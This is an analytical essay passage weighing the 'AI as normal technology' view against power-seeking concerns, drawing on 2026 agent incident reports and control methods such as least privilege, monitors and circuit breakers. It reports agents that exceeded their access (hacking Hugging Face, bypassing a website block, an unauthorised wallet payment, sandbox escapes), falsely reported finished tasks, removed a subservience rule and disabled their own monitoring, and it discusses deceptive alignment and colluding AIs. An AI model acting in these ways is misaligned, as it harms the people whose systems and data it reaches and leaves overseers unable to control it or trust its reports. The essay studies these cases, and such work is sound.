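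Most of the failures in the February 2026 study *Agents of Chaos* look like malfunctions. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and software tools. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, isolated from the researchers' computers, where it could run any command and rewrite its own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents by email and on the chat service Discord, and many tried to break them.

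The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent had no way to delete an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its whole email program. Agents also reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study shows that they happen but not how often. Some of their attempts to cause failures did not succeed, as when one agent refused to help forge the sender of an email.

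The agents showed little sign of seeking power. OpenClaw prompted them every thirty minutes to check whether anything needed doing, and they could have used these check-ins to pursue a long project. They very rarely did, and they asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Scheduling bugs may explain some of this, but the pattern continued after an update fixed part of the problem. Defenders of the normal-technology view see what happened as a set of ordinary security failures by software to which people had given far too much access.

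Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a system would have to prove itself reliable in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. On a personal computer, the AI agent OpenClaw has access by default to all the owner's files, passwords and services. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. People did decide how much autonomy to delegate, but contrary to that expectation, many decided before anyone had shown that the agents were reliable.

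### Too much persistence

By the summer, more capable models were failing in the opposite way. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how they were being graded. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository. Nobody had granted the agents access to Hugging Face's systems, so the incident is direct evidence for the third premise. But they seem to have been pursuing the goal OpenAI set them, which was to do well on the test.

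OpenAI later published a list of such cases, which had grown to 19 by mid-October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most occurred in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a government website blocked an agent's request, and the agent got round the block and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In its written reasoning, the agent had repeatedly asked whether this was ethical. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It reasoned that the wallet's details were public and the funds "effectively abandoned".

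These two agents were over-persistent. A malfunctioning tool would more likely have stopped at the block or returned a useless answer, and each agent seems to have sought the data or the money only for its task. In a September case, an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). This may be the closest thing on OpenAI's list to an agent having an aim of its own, though it too could have been a means of finishing a job.

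In an essay that Forlini quotes, Bengio argues that automated graders probably rewarded cheating in earlier training whenever they failed to detect it, which made the models more likely to cheat again. If he is right, the fault lies in how OpenAI trained its models. Narayanan and Kapoor had singled out a similar design as notorious, but they had expected such agents to be ineffective, and these agents got the data and made the payment.

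The Australian case tests the idea that institutions decide how much autonomy agents have. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia had delegated nothing to the agent and, unaware of the breach, could not respond for about three months.

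Anthropic reported similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which again points to over-persistence. One case looks more like a malfunction. In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It is hard to see how this could have gained the model any power. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

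In a separate assessment of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its models' actions were misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercises, never tried to hide evidence, and sometimes tried to stop. When the company edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real-world harm. This makes it harder to explain the behaviour as a model simply mistaking the real world for a simulation.

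After these incidents, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and Anthropic suspended live access for its internal evaluations. Defenders of the normal-technology view see this as delegation, since the companies had left the agents too much access and then took it away. Those who fear power-seeking would point out that the agents obtained the access before people found out, and that a more capable agent might use that interval to make its access hard to remove. The incidents support the third premise on a small scale, but they do not show that an agent could keep what it had taken when people tried to take it back.

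### Who is responsible

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the policy analyst Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. In his view, the agents that hacked Hugging Face were only misbehaving.

Others object to the word "rogue" because it shifts too much blame away from companies. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour, rather than on management's decisions and the environment the company designed, risk helping the company defend itself. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) compares the agents to a car with defective brakes. Both papers treat AI as a tool in the social sense that its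 manufacturer is answerable for it. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't settle the dispute about power, because a company can be fully liable for something it cannot stop.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a much simpler program. A Cornell graduate student wrote the worm to gauge the size of the early internet, but a bug made it spread out of his control to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The foundation draws a hopeful lesson, since the accident led to the first computer emergency response team and eventually to an international network of them, though that took until about 2005. A capable agent may be harder to contain than the worm, which could not change its methods when administrators blocked it.

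## Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control capable AI agents without first ensuring that they have the right aims. Alignment shapes what a model tries to do, whereas control limits, monitors and corrects what it does, whatever its aims. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that control needs no scientific breakthrough, because engineers already use suitable methods on ordinary software and dangerous machinery. They agree that keeping a "galaxy brain" in a box would be terrifying, but they are confident in control because they think AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI.

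### One agent under several controls

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, emails suppliers about mistakes and makes payments from a company account.

The firm first audits the agent by running it on a thousand old invoices, with some forgeries mixed in, and checking which ones it would have paid. It repeats the audit every few months. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access its job requires, so it can pay suppliers on an approved list but cannot add a supplier or open the payroll files. Monitoring covers problems the audit missed. A separate program looks for anything unusual, such as new bank details on an invoice or a burst of emails at night, and alerts a clerk. A fail-safe puts the system into a safe state when something breaks, so if the invoice database goes down, payments stop. A circuit breaker does the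 same when the agent crosses a threshold, for instance by trying to pay out more than £50,000 in a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor list many other methods. The firm could hold each payment for a day so that a clerk can cancel it, train the agent to refer doubtful invoices to a person, or have a simpler, more reliable model check what the agent proposes.

The £50,000 limit works the same way whether the agent has misread an invoice, fallen for a fraud or acquired an aim of its own. But an agent that stayed just under the limit could lose the firm almost £50,000 a day until somebody noticed. The limit also protects the firm only if the agent cannot change it. Emails are harder to control than payments, because nobody can take back a confidential message once it is sent, or cap the damage it does.

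### The limits of approval and alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor treat human approval of every action as the opposite extreme from relying on alignment alone, which leaves every safety decision to the model. If the wholesaler's agent handles 300 invoices a day, a clerk who spends a minute approving each one will need five hours, and will probably soon stop reading them. Monitoring would let the same clerk concentrate on the dozen that look odd. Narayanan and Kapoor object to approving every action, which they call an extreme form of human oversight, but not to oversight in general.

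Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to relying on alignment is that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. Someone planning a phishing attack can ask a model to collect public information about an employee and then to write a persuasive email. Each task is harmless by itself, and only the attacker's code connects them. A thief with the password of a wholesaler's finance director could ask the company's AI agent to send customers new bank details, in exactly the words the real director would use. Access to the director's private messages could help the model detect the fraud, but it would violate the principle of least privilege and give thieves more to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences downstream, in email filters, browser protections and staff training. They accept that alignment has reduced harmful and biased outputs and that it obstructs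 casual misuse.

This argument is strong for misuse but weaker for misalignment. The OpenAI agent that got round a government website's block to download hospital data did not need more information about its user. Its reasoning had already raised the question of whether the act was ethical, and a better-aligned model might have stopped there. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defences against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity, also protect against misaligned AI. That is true of the website, but it doesn't settle how much more protection alignment could add.

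### Proving itself in minor tasks

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the same argument against catastrophic misalignment as it does about a robot sent for paperclips: organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important work, and a system that misreads its goals would fail there first. If such a system were trusted with important decisions anyway, it would still face financial controls, safety regulations and other institutional checks.

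A deceptive system might not fail in lower-stakes work. In "deceptive alignment", a model appears aligned during testing but behaves harmfully once it has enough power. Such a model would pass the early tests because it understood what its testers wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

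Those other AI systems could be misaligned too. In one ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, America and China each rely on a misaligned AI for defence against the other's, and the two AIs make a deal. The project concedes that defence might still work if only some systems were misaligned. The wholesaler would therefore need a checking model it could trust, which brings back part of the alignment problem, although a simple model with one narrow job should be easier to test. A checker also can't fully rely on what a model writes about its own reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that this does not always accurately reflect the model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

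Competition is also a problem for the argument, because a company in a hurry may give an AI system power before it has proved reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies neglected safety while other people suffered the harm. The races ended once inspections and liability made the companies pay. They expect less of a race between countries, since accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which provoked a public backlash in many countries, whereas nuclear weapons led to an arms race.

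The historical cases are encouraging, but regulation in those industries generally came after many people had died, and a society can learn this way only from accidents it survives. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulators might be too late if companies adopted AI very quickly, though in April 2025 they had not seen adoption that fast in consequential tasks.

Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of adoption. In July 2025, xAI released an update of its chatbot Grok, apparently without testing it properly, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The company took Grok down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict a failure in fairly minor work like this, since Grok did not control anything like a payment system, but their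 argument suggests much harsher consequences for xAI than it faced. Alexander also objects that they leave out military AI. Armies depend on models from civilian laboratories, so he expects military rivalry to discourage governments from controlling those laboratories.

### Hackers and intelligence services

The AI Futures Project accepts that control is an important part of safety while AI is close to human level. In its scenario, even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. It also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and showed little agency. But it doubts that AI will stay that way, and thinks the comparison with phishing would fail if it didn't.

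To explain why, Alexander borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all adversaries into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. Against everyone else, a good password and some caution about strange emails will probably do. Against Mossad, nothing will. Ordinary cybersecurity is the easier problem because defenders can assume that:

- their own tools are on their side;
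- no attacker will spend a state's resources on them;
- hackers will never escape or overturn the legal order.

Alexander thinks a hostile superintelligence would violate all these assumptions. Intelligence services already have to work without some of them. The CIA, for example, has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is. Alexander regards this concern with loyalty as the equivalent of alignment.

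The comparison shows why control alone might be insufficient, and why alignment alone would be too. Intelligence services vet their employees but still apply the principle of least privilege, restricting what each one can see, because vetting sometimes fails. The comparison also applies only if AI becomes as formidable as Mossad. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it will, because they think AI will not far surpass people who use it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view that control needs no technical breakthrough, but allows that their policies may be right for a different reason, which is that slowing down defensive AI while attackers improve theirs would be dangerous.

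If control mainly gives people more time, they have to use it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, force laboratories to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor also want transparency and less concentrated power, but not a deliberate slowdown.

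### Common ground

The two groups agree on a great deal about current systems. In July 2025 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the wider group together and drafted the joint statement that Asterisk Magazine published in November.

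All of them agree that nobody has solved alignment for current AI systems, and that on the present course these systems will stay misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They therefore advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and giving none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe. They would not let current AI control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions on its own. They want independent auditors to evaluate models during and at the end of training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also agree that rapid, secret AI progress would be dangerous even if it did not lead to superintelligence.

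Both sides moved somewhat from the positions their critics attribute to them. Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed research on aligning future systems as well as present ones, and the AI 2027 team agreed that people need controls that work even if nobody solves alignment. They still disagree about strong AGI. The AI 2027 team expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, which would make alignment essential. For the same reason, it is more willing than Narayanan and Kapoor to consider giving AI important responsibilities one day, if developers can rigorously show that the system is aligned or adequately controlled.

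### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They think the uncertainty about it is epistemic, because the risk depends on testable assumptions about how AI systems behave. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of a fact that is already settled, such as the course of the asteroid YR4. They contrast it with stochastic uncertainty, which is about events that have yet to unfold, such as the start of a nuclear war, and which further observation is unlikely to remove.

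Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In a standard cost-benefit calculation, a 10% chance of an outcome with value *U* counts as 0.1 × *U*. An insurer can use this method for car accidents because it has records of many past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable past cases and no precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead fund research to reduce the uncertainty and choose policies that help even if their own assumptions are wrong. They are wary of restricting people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

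Alexander's first objection is that the distinction is incoherent. Forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Both outcomes could also depend on unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. Someone with complete foreknowledge would give either catastrophe a probability of 0% or 100%.

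The distinction depends on whether research could answer the question, so the spread of forecasts today is weak evidence against it. The Taiwan example is a stronger objection because it shows that part of the risk of nuclear war is also epistemic, which makes the difference one of degree, as Alexander says. Another weakness of the asteroid comparison is that an asteroid follows the same path whether or not anyone is watching, but a deceptive model might behave well because someone is testing it. Researchers could then conclude that the risk was zero when it was not.

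Alexander's second objection is that dismissing speculative risks would have been disastrous at the start of a pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. The "growthers" saw how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. The "base-raters" thought the worst scenarios unlikely, because most of the world usually does not change very quickly. Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor reason like the base-raters. He thinks people should act on their best guess when the conditions for a disaster seem to be in place, without waiting for certainty.

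He acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell policymakers to ignore speculative risks. By their principles, a government in 2019 should have stockpiled masks and expanded testing, which would help in any epidemic. A lockdown would have been much harder to justify while experts still disagreed about the virus. His example is therefore unfair if it implies that they would have done nothing, but it is a fair warning about delay, since waiting for agreement is dangerous when infections double every few days.

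### OpenAI's controls in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) shows how some of these methods work in practice. OpenAI reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, and improved both the model's alignment and its monitoring. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, it found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity.

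This was much like the process Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which a system fails in a limited setting and its owner redesigns it. But the failures appeared in real use after the model had passed its tests, so a laboratory that skipped the trial period would have missed them.

Containment also failed more than once. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in the Hugging Face incident its agents got past controls meant to isolate them. According to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, the company paused some of its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A research model then gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

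OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes that pause and the company's new safeguards. Frontier training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can also halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. These are ordinary engineering measures, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. However, someone must first give the order, and OpenAI had taken months to discover some of its agents' earlier breaches. The automatic stop shortens that delay only for cases where monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

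In October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring in two recent cases. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent would not have permission to alter its own monitor, so the cases suggest poor design more than a flaw in the idea of control. They also show that even a leading laboratory can get the design wrong.

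OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. It now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release, a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual proof of reliability. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is a problem for the claim that methods from older industries are enough, since an argument that one model is safe may not hold for its successor.

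Control also adds computing overhead, which The Next Web put at 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. It also reported that Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories in September, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI slowed down without such an agreement, though only after its models had escaped. This is some evidence that competition need not prevent caution.
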